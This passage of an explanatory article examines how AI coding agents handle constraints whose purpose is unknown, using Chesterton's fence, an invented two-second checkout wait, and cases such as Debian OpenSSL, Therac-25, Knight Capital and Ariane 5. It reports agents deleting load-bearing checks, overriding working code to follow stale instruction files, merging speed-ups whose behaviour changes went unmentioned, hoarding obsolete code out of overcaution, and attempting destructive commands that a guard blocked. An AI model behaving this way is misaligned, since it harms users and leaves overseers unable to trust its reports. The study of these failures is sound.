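# AI agents that remove or rewrite constraints they do not understand

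## What an unexplained constraint is and how an agent meets one

A constraint is a limit on how a program or organization works, such as a check in code, a delay, a test, a required signature, or a written rule. It is unexplained when whoever is about to change it does not know what it is for. Someone else may know, but that person may have left the company years ago.

Programmers and managers have always had to deal with such constraints, but AI models now make some of the changes. A coding agent is an AI model that uses tools to read files, edit them and run commands with little supervision. People ask agents to speed up old programs, remove code that looks dead, and refactor, which means changing the structure of code while keeping its behaviour the same. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) drew on a dataset of 2.7 million changes that agents had proposed to software projects.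 The results are mixed. All seven models in *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark of 200 cleanup tasks, caused regressions, which are failures in something that worked before the change.

### Chesterton's fence

The usual starting point is a parable by G. K. Chesterton, from the chapter "The Drift from Domesticity" in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. A wiser reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think. If he can come back and explain what the fence is for, the wiser reformer may let him destroy it.

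Most people know a shorter version, that you should never take a fence down until you know why somebody put it up. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces that wording to a 1945 notebook of John F. Kennedy's. Chesterton lets reformers remove a fence once they understand its purpose, which is easy to miss in the short version. The longer passage, reprinted in Muehlenberg's *On Chesterton's Fence* (2022), gives three grounds for removal: the purposes were bad, they have since become bad, or the fence no longer serves them. Chesterton gives the example of Joan of Arc, who knew why women wore skirts and was for that reason "most justified in not wearing one".

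The passage does not cover the case where a reformer thinks hard and still cannot find the fence's purpose. Taken literally, it would require the fence to stay up permanently.

### A two-second wait

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop's payment program reads each order's record, waits two seconds, reads the record again, and then charges the customer's card if the order still stands. Programmers can leave notes for human readers in the code, called comments, but none explains the wait.

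The wait prevents double charges when customers press the "order" button twice and create two orders. An old warehouse system on another machine cancels the duplicate, but it records the cancellation about a second late. The payment program's second reading comes after that and shows the duplicate as cancelled. Without the wait, both orders look valid when the program charges the customer, who then pays twice.

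A constraint like this is load-bearing, meaning that removing it would cause harm, whether or not anyone knows that. For nearly all customers, who pressed the button only once, the constraint just wastes two seconds.

The same lines of code could have had a different history, and the file would look the same. The reason for them may still hold, as in the story so far, or it may have lapsed. For example, the shop may have replaced the warehouse system last spring with one that cancels duplicates before they reach the payment program, so every customer now waits unnecessarily.

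There may also never have been a good reason for the wait. Suppose a programmer, under pressure from complaints about double charges, guessed that timing was the cause and added the wait. The actual cause was a faulty button on the web page, which a colleague repaired the same afternoon. When the complaints stopped, people credited the wait and left it in.

A constraint can serve a purpose its author did not intend. Suppose the programmer added the pause because the card company rejected requests that came too fast, and reread the order afterwards only in case the customer had edited it. The pause also caught late cancellations, which nobody at the shop had heard of. Years later, the card company lifts its limit. Anyone who looks up the original reason will correctly find that it no longer applies, but removing the pause will still make people pay twice.

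Chesterton's grounds for removal work well when the reason for a constraint has lapsed or was never good, but they work badly for the card company's pause. A reformer who learned how the pause arose and established that its original purpose was gone would meet every requirement of the longer passage and remove it, even though it still protects customers' money. The parable itself sets a different test, that the reformer should see "the use of it". Read literally, this test would protect a useless fence forever, since nobody can see a use that does not exist. It can also be read as a demand to find out what the fence does now, regardless of who intended it, and a reformer who did so would keep the pause. This second reading is more useful for software, but it takes more work because the reformer must investigate the present system as well as the past.

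### What the agent reads and what it cannot see

Someone now asks a coding agent to make the checkout faster. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes the work as a loop of three phases that blend together: gather context, take action, and verify the results.

The agent times the checkout and finds that a single line takes 2 of the 2.3 seconds. It opens the file and sees that the code reads the order, waits, and reads it again. The wait and the second reading look wasteful. Qi and colleagues classified 1,262 performance problems that agents had set out to fix, and repeated computation was the most common, at 27%. In two thirds of those cases the agent's remedy was caching, which means keeping the first result and reusing it. Caching would be a mistake in the shop's code, because the first reading misses the cancellation.

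Next the agent can check the version history, the record that a tool such as git keeps of every change to the code. Each entry, or commit, contains the changed lines and a short message from the author. Claude Code can see the recent commits and can run git commands to look up older ones. Suppose it finds that the wait was added six years ago, in a commit whose whole message is "fix checkout".

The message lacks the rationale for the decision, including the need behind it and the alternatives that the programmer rejected. In *Lore*, a proposal for richer commit messages, Stetsenko (2026) argues that this is normal. On this account, an agent can learn what exists from the code and what should be true from the tests, but the history, which should explain why, mostly repeats what the code already shows. Stetsenko reports no measurements, so it is unclear how common the problem is. A better history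 would not be enough by itself, since an agent may have the history and still use it badly, as *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) warns.

A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the expected one. The shop has tests for a successful charge, a declined card and a receipt. They run against a stand-in for the warehouse system that responds at once. No test includes a late cancellation, so they all pass with or without the wait. An agent that equates passing tests with unchanged behaviour will conclude that the wait does nothing. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark of speed-up tasks from real projects, also measures correctness by whether the project's existing unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) still pass.

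Before anything else, the agent read an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which a team leaves standing directions for agents. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, according to its website, and the popular contents are build and test commands, code style and security considerations. The shop's file could also include a line about late cancellations, which would settle the matter, but it doesn't.

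The instruction file might even contain a rule that contradicts the code, such as an old style rule against fixed waits, and agents give such rules a lot of weight. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and the working code followed another. With no guidance on which should win, two agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. In 20 of its 80 runs, one of them, Codex CLI, also rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu's explanation is that training teaches models to rank instructions above anything a tool returns. The instruction file counts as an instruction, but the agent sees the code only by opening it with a file-reading tool. These conflicts were over conventions, such as how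 to report a message or store an amount of money, whereas the wait is a safeguard. But if the ranking is general, agents will tend to favor a written rule over a safeguard that contradicts it and exists only as code.

The agent cannot see much of the information that would explain the constraint. The warehouse system's code is in another repository, the store that holds a project's files and their history. The log that would show cancellations arriving late is on a server the agent cannot access. The complaint that led to the constraint is in an old email, and the programmer who dealt with it works elsewhere.

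Reasons are sometimes recorded in places like these. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that issued a warning whenever it failed to find a particular security component. A developer deleted the warning because the component's absence is normal on one of the platforms where the program runs, a reason recorded in the developers' discussion of the change. Two agents given the same pruning task both produced valid code, but one deleted the warning, as the developer had, and the other kept it and deleted different messages nearby.

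### Delete, rewrite or preserve

In the shop example, one of the agent's three options is to delete the wait and the second reading. The checkout then takes 0.3 seconds and the tests pass, but it charges customers twice if they press the button twice.

The agent can rewrite the constraint, replacing it with other code meant to do the same job. This could be the best outcome if the new code checked directly whether the warehouse system had finished with the order. But the agent needs to know what the job is to write a good replacement. If it cuts the wait to half a second as a cautious compromise, it removes the protection as completely as if it had deleted the line, because the cancellation takes a second to arrive.

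Alternatively, the agent can keep the wait, look for savings in the remaining 0.3 seconds, and report that most of the delay comes from a line whose purpose it could not find. This will look a lot like failure to the person who asked for a faster checkout.

If the agent changes the code, it will normally submit a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it is merged into the main code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes pull requests as a way to catch problems early and keep a history of what changed and why. In the shop, the reviewer sees a few lines gone and a much faster checkout. A reviewer who has never heard of the late cancellations has no reason to object. Qi and colleagues found that deletions made up a larger share of the changed lines in speed-ups that maintainers merged than in those they rejected (0.26 against 0.15), so a small deletion is, if anything,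 the kind of change that gets merged. They also found that 61% of rejections came with no stated reason. Even a reviewer who knows about the warehouse may close the request without saying why, and the next agent will then not know about the warehouse either.

Qi and colleagues also took 30 merged speed-ups and ran each against the version it had replaced, on inputs that the original tests never reached. In 14 of them, the new code behaved differently in a way that its description did not mention. One of the 14 involved a rate limiter, which restricts how many requests a client may send. After the change, a client that had gone over its limit could send requests again as soon as more than 1,024 clients were active. This closely resembles the payment example, since someone merged a change to make code faster and a limit stopped holding in a situation that nobody had tested. The 30 speed-ups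 were not a random sample, because Qi and colleagues chose changes that touched a test and that they could get to run, so the result does not show how often agents change behaviour without mentioning it.

An edit is easier to undo than its effects. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can go back, but according to Anthropic's guide, actions on remote systems such as databases can't be undone this way. Putting the wait back into the payment program takes a minute, but refunding the customers who paid twice takes longer and can't start until somebody notices the extra charges.

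### The same problem in an office

Agents can also meet unexplained constraints outside code. Suppose a firm pays no invoice until a second manager has signed it, and nobody in the accounts department remembers why. The firm asks an agent to shorten the time between invoice and payment. The agent reads the written procedure and two years of payment records, and finds that the second signature adds four days and that the second manager has never formally refused an invoice. It can propose dropping the signature, requiring it only for large sums, or keeping it.

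A few suppliers send the same invoice twice, to different departments, but the records do not show this. The second manager, who sees every department's invoices, recognizes the duplicates and throws them away before anyone enters them. The firm may have introduced the signature for this purpose, or it may have only wanted to keep the second manager informed about spending and got the protection by accident. In another firm with the same rule, the signature might be left over from a merger, or a consultant might have copied it from a template without thinking.

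An office has no tests to run, and no version history unless somebody kept minutes, but someone can walk down the corridor and ask the second manager. The manager might not be the constraint's owner, meaning the person or body with authority to keep, change or drop it. The owner in this firm is probably the finance director, who may know less about the duplicates than the manager does.

There are three main views of what the agent should do about the wait or the signature. One is that it should find out what the constraint is for before removing it. Another is that it should remove the constraint in a way it can quickly reverse, and watch what breaks. The third is that the decision belongs to the owner, so the agent should report what it has found and leave the constraint in place until the owner decides.

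## The case for finding the purpose before removing anything

Someone who holds that the purpose comes first would tell the agent to leave the shop's two-second wait alone until it can say what the wait does. Programmers add fixes to working programs over the years and seldom write the reasons beside them. A fix often looks ugly or redundant to anyone who never met the problem, so failing to see a use for a line is very weak evidence that it has none.

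### Old code as a store of fixes

The best-known version of this argument comes from Joel Spolsky. *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000) argues against rewriting a program from scratch, as the browser company Netscape had just done. Spolsky describes a function that should only display a window but has grown to two pages, full of odd additions that nobody can explain. He writes that these additions are bug fixes. One is for a customer whose computer lacked Internet Explorer, another for computers short of memory, and another for people who pull out a floppy disk while the program is still using it. Each bug took weeks of real use to show up, and the programmer might then have spent a couple of days reproducing it. The fix might be only two characters long, so someone reading the code can't see how long the bug took to find.

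Spolsky also explains that programmers misjudge old code because reading code is harder than writing it, and they blame the code for the difficulty.

He gives no figures, and he was arguing against full rewrites, which lose every fix at once, whereas an agent that deletes one check loses at most one. He was relaxed about smaller changes. On the Juno project, his team spent several months moving code around and, by his account, introduced no new bugs. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, called the essay mostly good advice and said it was why Linux kernel developers tend to turn old code into new code gradually.

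Hardly anybody now needs two of the fixes Spolsky describes, one that kept the program working on old versions of Windows 95 and one for floppy disks. A programmer who knows what they were for can quickly delete both, but one who doesn't has to keep them or risk breaking something.

A missing explanation does the most damage when people treat it as evidence that code has no purpose. A developer of the Python programming language, posting as pitrou (2010), looked into some encryption code from 1999 and found no record of a review discussion. "The only thing we can do is assume it's useless", the developer wrote, and proposed removing it. The developer may have been right, but a missing record suggests that code is useless only if useful code usually has one.

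Suppose that half of the odd-looking checks in a program are useful, and that a reader misses the purpose of 8 in 10 useful ones. Out of 100 checks, the reader will see no purpose for 90, and 40 of those are useful. Failing to see a purpose therefore raises the chance that a check is useless from 50% to only 56%. If the reader missed only 1 in 10 useful checks, that chance would be 91%. The case for finding a check's purpose before removing it gets weaker as readers search better and miss fewer purposes.

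A constraint can have uses that nobody intended. Hyrum's law, a rule of thumb named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, is that once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its makers promised. Oren Eini (2026) adds in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* that surprisingly few users are enough, and that they come to rely on things like a program's speed and the order in which it lists the items in a data file. The pause that caught late cancellations by luck was a dependency of this kind. Hyrum's law isn't enough to decide what to keep, though, because if somebody depends on every behaviour, every change harms somebody, and avoiding all harm would mean never improving the program.

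Eini, who reviews changes to a program of more than a million lines, extends Spolsky's argument to code that agents write. He imagines a developer who spends a week with an agent, adjusting part of a program until it behaves exactly as it should. Six months later a model rewrites that part from scratch because it can, and that work is lost. Even if the new code looks cleaner and an agent wrote both versions, it has not had the review, testing and real use that the old code had.

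*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a proposal for monitoring coding agents, makes the same case about single checks. It argues that agents are good at tidying code that looks bad, but that the ugly parts of old systems, such as delay loops and seemingly redundant checks, often guard against undocumented quirks. The tidied code may pass its tests and then fail in production, as the shop's code would. Neither Eini nor this proposal measured how often this happens.

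### Two identical lines in OpenSSL

The standard example comes from Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. It includes OpenSSL, a library that other programs use for encryption. Encryption keys must be hard to guess, so OpenSSL builds them from random numbers. It collects unpredictable data in an entropy pool, scrambles the data, and draws random numbers from the result.

The function RAND_add puts data into the pool, and RAND_bytes takes random numbers out. In 2006 both contained the same line of code, which mixed the contents of a buffer, a stretch of memory, into the pool. In RAND_add the buffer held unpredictable data that a program had just supplied, for example from the operating system's source of randomness, and this line was how that data entered the pool. In RAND_bytes the buffer was where the random numbers would be written, and it still held leftover data from earlier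 work. OpenSSL's developers mixed in these leftovers because doing so couldn't hurt and might add a little unpredictability. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, calls the practice mostly "voodoo and wishful thinking".

Reading leftover memory is usually a mistake, and Valgrind, a debugging tool, warns about it. On 19 April 2006 Richard Kettlewell reported such warnings in the Debian bug record *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006). According to Cox, Kettlewell had a correct fix. Kurt Roeckx, who maintained Debian's OpenSSL package, rejected it because other code set off the same warnings and he thought the fault must lie deeper. He traced the warnings to the two identical lines.

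On 1 May Roeckx wrote to openssl-dev, a mailing list about OpenSSL's development. He quoted both lines by number, explained that they added an uninitialised buffer to the pool, and suggested disabling them. He wrote that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (random number generator). The only effect he could see was that the pool might receive less entropy, and he asked what people thought.

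In *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, Edge (2008) identifies one of the people who replied as Ulf Möller, who had an OpenSSL email address. Möller wrote, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Another reader of the list agreed and mentioned that OpenSSL already had a setting, PURIFY, that stopped the warnings.

Roeckx disabled both lines. Disabling the one in RAND_bytes did no harm. But Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues explain in *When Private Keys are Public* (2009) that without its line, RAND_add mixed in the length of the data but no longer the data itself. The pool now started from the same state on every machine, and almost the only thing that varied was the process ID, the number an operating system gives each running program, which RAND_bytes mixed in separately.

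Process IDs ran from 1 to 32,767, so a given kind of processor could generate only 32,767 possible keys of each type and size. Debian counts 98,301 across three kinds of processor. Yilek and colleagues also allowed for differences between OpenSSL versions and for a file that only some users have, and counted 294,912 for each key size. An attacker could generate the whole list in hours or days, then look up a server's public key to find the matching private key.

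*New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), Debian's official warning of 13 May 2008, dates the first vulnerable version to 17 September 2006. Tests were unlikely to catch the fault in the meantime. Cox points out that the numbers any one program received looked perfectly random, but another program had a good chance of receiving the same ones. He could not think of a plausible test that would have found this. According to Cox's readers, Luciano Bello found the fault by accident when he needed a lot of prime numbers and kept getting duplicates. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is by someone who had noticed the problem nearly a year earlier and had not reported it.

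Debian could easily put the line back, but the weak keys stayed in use. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers and found 751 with weak keys. Of the servers that were vulnerable when the survey began, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. In *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, Böck (2024) checked 355,055 keys for signing email and found that 855 still came from the guessable set.

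### Why asking was not enough

Ben Laurie, a member of the OpenSSL team, wrote in *The perils of security tools* (2008) that the lesson was "never fix a bug you don't understand". But Roeckx knew that he didn't understand the lines, said so, and asked the people most likely to know. He roughly followed the rule of finding the purpose before removing anything, and the answer he got was wrong about one of the two lines.

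Part of the trouble was that Roeckx's question assumed both lines fed leftover memory into the pool. Möller correctly replied that leftover memory contains "not much" entropy, but nobody asked what else the line in RAND_add fed into the pool. Roeckx had given line numbers but not function names, which Cox thinks might have helped. Cox also suspects that PURIFY misled people. It switched off only the line in RAND_bytes, which could have been a hint that the two lines served different purposes, but it seems to have made the identical line in RAND_add look equally dispensable.

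It was also unclear who had approved what. Laurie later said that openssl-dev was the wrong place to ask, but Edge found that OpenSSL's website described the list as the place to discuss the library's development, and that the address Laurie recommended was not in the documentation. One of Cox's readers objected that "if it helps with debugging" fell well short of approval for a public release, and Cox conceded that the exchange could be read that way.

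Cox believes that a proper review, with the old and new versions of the file side by side, would probably have caught the mistake, but there is some reason to doubt it. In *The actual change*, Hudson (2008), who explained the fault in Debian's bug record, admits that he missed the difference in context when he first read the patch, even though he already knew it had caused a serious security hole.

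It would have been better to check what the code that calls RAND_add passes in. One caller passes in data from the operating system's random source, which no theory about leftover memory explains. So anyone who defends finding the purpose first has to require an explanation that fits the specific line where it appears, and somebody has to check that explanation against the code, even if it comes from a person who ought to know. An agent may be at even greater risk than Roeckx was of acting on a wrong explanation, since it can come up with a plausible one by itself.

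### The interlocks of the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

The machine could treat shallow tumours with electrons or deeper ones with X-rays. In lecture slides on the case, Feitelson explains that the electron mode used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the area, while the X-ray mode used an intense one. Mixing up the modes could therefore be very dangerous.

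An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware to prevent this. Independent circuits monitored the spreading of the beam, and mechanical interlocks could physically stop the machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL had built the Therac-20 around an older machine that hospitals had used without any computer, so its software only added convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around a computer from the start, gave the software more of the safety work, and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware protections.

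The software ran several tasks at once that shared memory without proper coordination, so the result could depend on which task reached the memory first. Programmers call this defect a race condition. Feitelson traces the accidents to race conditions in reading what the operator had typed. The Therac-20's software contained the same error that Leveson and Turner connect with the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas. The error had injured nobody on the Therac-20 because the interlocks caught it, and nobody recognized it until after the Therac-25 accidents.

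AECL studied the new machine's safety in March 1983. It left any remaining programming errors out of the analysis, on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them. It also put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the number. In February 1986, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. The first of the two Tyler overdoses happened less than a month later.

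This is only partly a case of an unexplained constraint, because AECL's engineers presumably knew what interlocks are for and thought software could do the same job. They didn't know that the interlocks on the Therac-20 were masking a fault in its software. They needed to know what these interlocks were catching as well as what interlocks are generally for.

The eventual repairs restored hardware protection. The final *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* called for ten hardware changes, the most significant of which were interlocks. Three decades later, however, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

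The accidents also count against part of Spolsky's argument. He trusted old code because people had used it for years and found its bugs, but the Therac-20's software had a clean record in use because of the interlocks. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, and that rewriting all the software to get a clean and simple design may often be safer. They also recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody undoes them by accident.

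### Cases that people remember

People know about Debian and the Therac-25 because both ended badly, and nobody writes an article about deleting a useless check without consequences. Such stories therefore can't show what share of all removals cause harm, which might be one in ten or one in a hundred thousand. Even these sources contain signs that removals often go well. Cox says he has edited a lot of code he didn't fully understand, and he calls the mistakes he admits to "embarrassing". One of the two lines that Roeckx disabled was also unnecessary.

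People who favor finding the purpose first usually accept all this but point to the size of the losses. A removal that saves little and on rare occasions does enormous harm can be a bad bet even if it nearly always turns out fine. Roeckx gained a quieter debugging tool, which the PURIFY setting already offered, but his change compromised the secrecy of keys generated on Debian and its offshoots over about twenty months. AECL avoided having to duplicate some hardware, but patients died as a result.

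That is a good reply for random number generators and radiation machines, but it is too broad as a general rule. Almost any line might protect something, and a team that took every such possibility seriously would never delete anything. Keeping useless code can also be dangerous. OpenSSL's developers kept the line in RAND_bytes because they thought it was harmless, but it produced most of the warnings that led Roeckx to look for something to disable. If they had deleted it years earlier, the line in RAND_add would probably have survived.

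This view is easier to defend if it demands more investigation where more could go wrong. Edge similarly writes that software protecting other systems has to meet a higher standard than a game does. An agent would then have to judge the stakes before it knows a constraint's purpose, which is often possible. For example, Roeckx was editing the random number generator of an encryption library, and the shop's two-second wait comes just before the program charges somebody's card.

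## The case for removing a constraint and watching what breaks

People who prefer to remove a constraint and watch what breaks guess that most constraints nobody can explain are leftovers. If so, a team that researches each one before deleting it would spend most of its time on constraints that don't matter. Meanwhile, the leftovers cause delays and extra work. The shop's wait delays every customer by two seconds, and programmers have to work around it. Google's *Testing Overview* describes how a half-second pause seems harmless in a single test but soon adds minutes to every run when it sits inside a widely used piece of test code.

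If a removal is easy to reverse, it may also be the easiest way to find out what the constraint does. The shop's programmer has left and the commit message is only "fix checkout", but if the shop removed the wait, double charges might reveal its purpose within days. Removal also tests what a constraint does now, which may not be clear from the original reason for it, as with the card company's pause.

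### Switching things off

In a scream test, system administrators switch a machine off and wait to see who complains. Microsoft used the method before moving its own computing to the cloud. In Microsoft's *Moving from a 'Scream Test' to holistic lifecycle management*, Pete Apple, an engineer who helped develop the idea, recalls that the team expected to remove a small number of unused machines. About 15% of the machines turned out to be unused.

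The Microsoft team wanted to be sure that a server was unused before turning it off. *Microsoft uses a scream test to silence its unused servers* (2022) explains that the team looked for machines whose processors were no more than 2% busy around the clock, then checked a database for a recorded owner. The team worked with owners to retire some of the machines.

A staged release limits the damage from a bad change. The team gives the new version to a few users or servers first, a step called a canary, and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. The shop could skip the wait for one order in a hundred and see whether refunds went up.

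Google also has a policy on who is to blame when a removal breaks something. Google calls it the Beyoncé Rule, after the song: "If you liked it, then you shoulda put a test on it." Google's infrastructure teams change code that thousands of other engineers rely on. If such a change breaks a product, and the automated tests run on every change did not reveal the problem, the product's team is at fault rather than the infrastructure team, because it should have written a test.

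Google reverses Chesterton's rule by putting the burden on the person who wants to keep something, not the person who wants to remove it. As the company grew, it became impractical for an engineer changing shared code to ask every affected team how to run its tests. But never changing anything is expensive. By 2006, Google had gone about five years without upgrading its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. So much code had come to depend on the old compiler's quirks that the upgrade was extremely painful. Google estimates that if it had then given up on upgrades, it might be paying around 25% more for computing.

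The rule works between colleagues who can all write tests. Under the rule, the shop's double charges would be the payment team's fault because it never tested for a late cancellation, but the customers who paid twice had no chance to write a test.

Elon Musk gives more aggressive advice, in the same spirit as the management writer Michael Hammer's call to obliterate office procedures. According to Fortune (2023), Musk's five rules for overhauling production came out of Tesla's struggle to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week. The second rule is to delete any part of the process you can before simplifying what is left. OODA Loop quotes him as saying that people who don't add things back into the design at least 10% of the time are clearly not deleting enough.

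If one deletion in ten is a mistake, deleting is still worthwhile overall as long as a mistake does less than nine times as much harm as a good deletion does good. That condition is easy to meet when engineers can put a part back into a design before anybody depends on it, and much harder to meet for a radiation machine in use. Musk's first step, before any deletion, is to make the requirements "less dumb", according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Reveals His 5-Step Engineering Protocol* (2021). He also wants a named person behind each requirement, so that anyone who questions it can ask somebody who knows why it was needed.

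### Old code that did harm

Leaving things alone can also be an expensive mistake. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because one of its servers ran code the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

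Knight's order router filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the router when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if it was used again.

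In July 2012 Knight set out to replace Power Peg with new code. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into millions. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes.

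If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the flag would have had nothing to start. But the accident also weakens the case for removing something and watching what breaks, because it happened while Knight was removing the old code. Knight had installed the new version in stages over several days. The 2005 change to the counter had disabled a limit, and nothing visibly broke for seven years because nobody ran the code. Before the market opened on the morning of the accident, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight then tried to reverse the change by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and they started running Power Peg too.

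Ariane 5 is a simpler example of leftover code causing harm. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that aligns the navigation unit on the ground. The software has no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.

The reason dated from earlier Ariane models, more than ten years before. If controllers halted the countdown in its last seconds, keeping the alignment running let them restart the countdown without realigning, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board presumed that people had thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

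Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. A number that the alignment software calculated from this speed grew too large for the 16 bits of memory set aside for it, and the resulting error shut down the navigation computer. The backup computer ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

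The Board recommended that no software function should run during flight unless it is needed. It also rejected the idea that software should count as correct until shown to be faulty, which goes against Spolsky's trust in old code. However, Ariane 5 is not a good argument against finding the purpose first, because the reason for the feature was on record and had plainly lapsed. Chesterton would have let the engineers delete it. The accident is evidence against the lazier policy of leaving working software alone without asking what it is for.

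The flight also lacked a safeguard that it needed. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three could not get too large or had a wide safety margin, but one of them was the number that grew too large. The Board found no justification for the decision in the source code, and the volume of other documents hid it from outside reviewers. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the failure, so watching for breakage could have worked before the launch.

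### Agents that keep too much

Some programmers complain that agents are too reluctant to change existing code. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern* (2026), a post on the blog Perhaps worth considering, describes agents that assume any code they find is there for a reason. They will add a fallback to support a feature that the programmer wrote yesterday and is now trying to replace. Constraints accumulate as a program grows. Few are critical, but agents preserve them all because they remember nothing from earlier sessions. Working out which ones matter then takes what the post calls "an obscene amount of work".

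The post contains no measurements, and the regressions in RepoClean show that agents also delete things they should keep. The post and RepoClean could both be right if agents are cautious by default and less cautious when asked to clean up.

*Chesterton's Fence is no more* makes a related argument about code that AI models write. Its author used to assume that colleagues had good reasons for their code, but then found a function that read a single value from a database and, if the connection failed, made up to five attempts with longer and longer pauses between them. A model had over-engineered a simple call, though a programmer might once have guessed that somebody added the retries after an outage. The author concludes that people should put more care into tests and assume that any untested behaviour is unnecessary and safe to remove.

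If many checks never had a reason, a check with no visible purpose is more likely to be useless. In the earlier example, where half of the odd-looking checks were useful, 56% of those with no visible purpose were useless. If only 1 check in 10 is useful, the figure rises to 92%, even though the reader is no better at spotting purposes.

But a system can come to depend on a constraint that nobody had a reason to add. If the database later begins to drop connections occasionally, the retries will hide this from users, just as the shop's pause happened to catch late cancellations. Knowing that a model wrote some code helps explain why it is there, but is much less useful for working out what has come to depend on it.

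The written rules people give agents accumulate too. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in the instruction files of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in the average file grew by 226% over its lifetime, and people became less likely to delete an instruction as it got older. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added an instruction, so they can't safely remove it. Two thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared when somebody rewrote most of a file at once, after which the file started growing again.

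These rewrites seem to remove some useful rules. In a small test with 680 pairs of tasks and instructions from real projects, rewrites cut the files by about three quarters, and the share of instructions that agents satisfied fell by 4.5 percentage points.

Testing instructions one at a time is safer, but it can mislead. Chakrabarti points out that two instructions may cover the same need, so deleting either one changes nothing while deleting both causes a failure. A team that tested each deletion separately and then made them all together would miss this. Trying every combination isn't practical, since the median file has 39 instructions, or about 550 billion subsets.

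### Five old failures, with and without their fixes

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, removed fixes to see whether the old failures came back. The study covers a single repository of personal records, such as job applications and language notes, which three agent tools edited every day. After each mistake that might recur, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a written rule or an automatic check. The written rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. Pruning by hand then removed about a third of the text, but it started growing again.

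For each of five past failures, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi made two copies of the repository as it was just before the fix and added the fix to one. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 (one run declined the task) |
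| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Putting a long dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a destructive command | Block on the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

In three of the four tasks that the agent finished, the failure did not come back without its fix, which suggests that some fixes were no longer needed. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in total, so this is a cheap way to look for obsolete rules. The agent declined the fifth task because another rule required it to put off inessential work near a deadline, and the computer's clock made old deadlines look close.

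The evidence is limited, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi acknowledges, because it comes from one repository with three runs per condition. An agent that still made a mistake in one run out of five would complete three runs without a mistake about half the time. The original failures had also happened with other models, and the replayed prompts may have lacked whatever caused them. In the cover letter task, both copies kept a written ban on long dashes, so the comparison tested only the automatic check.

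No run attempted the destructive command, so the replay did not test whether the block on it was still needed. In logs of ordinary work over about three and a half weeks, the same guard program stopped 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts at a forced push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. Some of these commands may have been harmless, and the guard did block at least one harmless edit. But anyone who removed the guard because six replays went well would have removed a program that was stopping risky commands every week.

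### Whether the breakage shows

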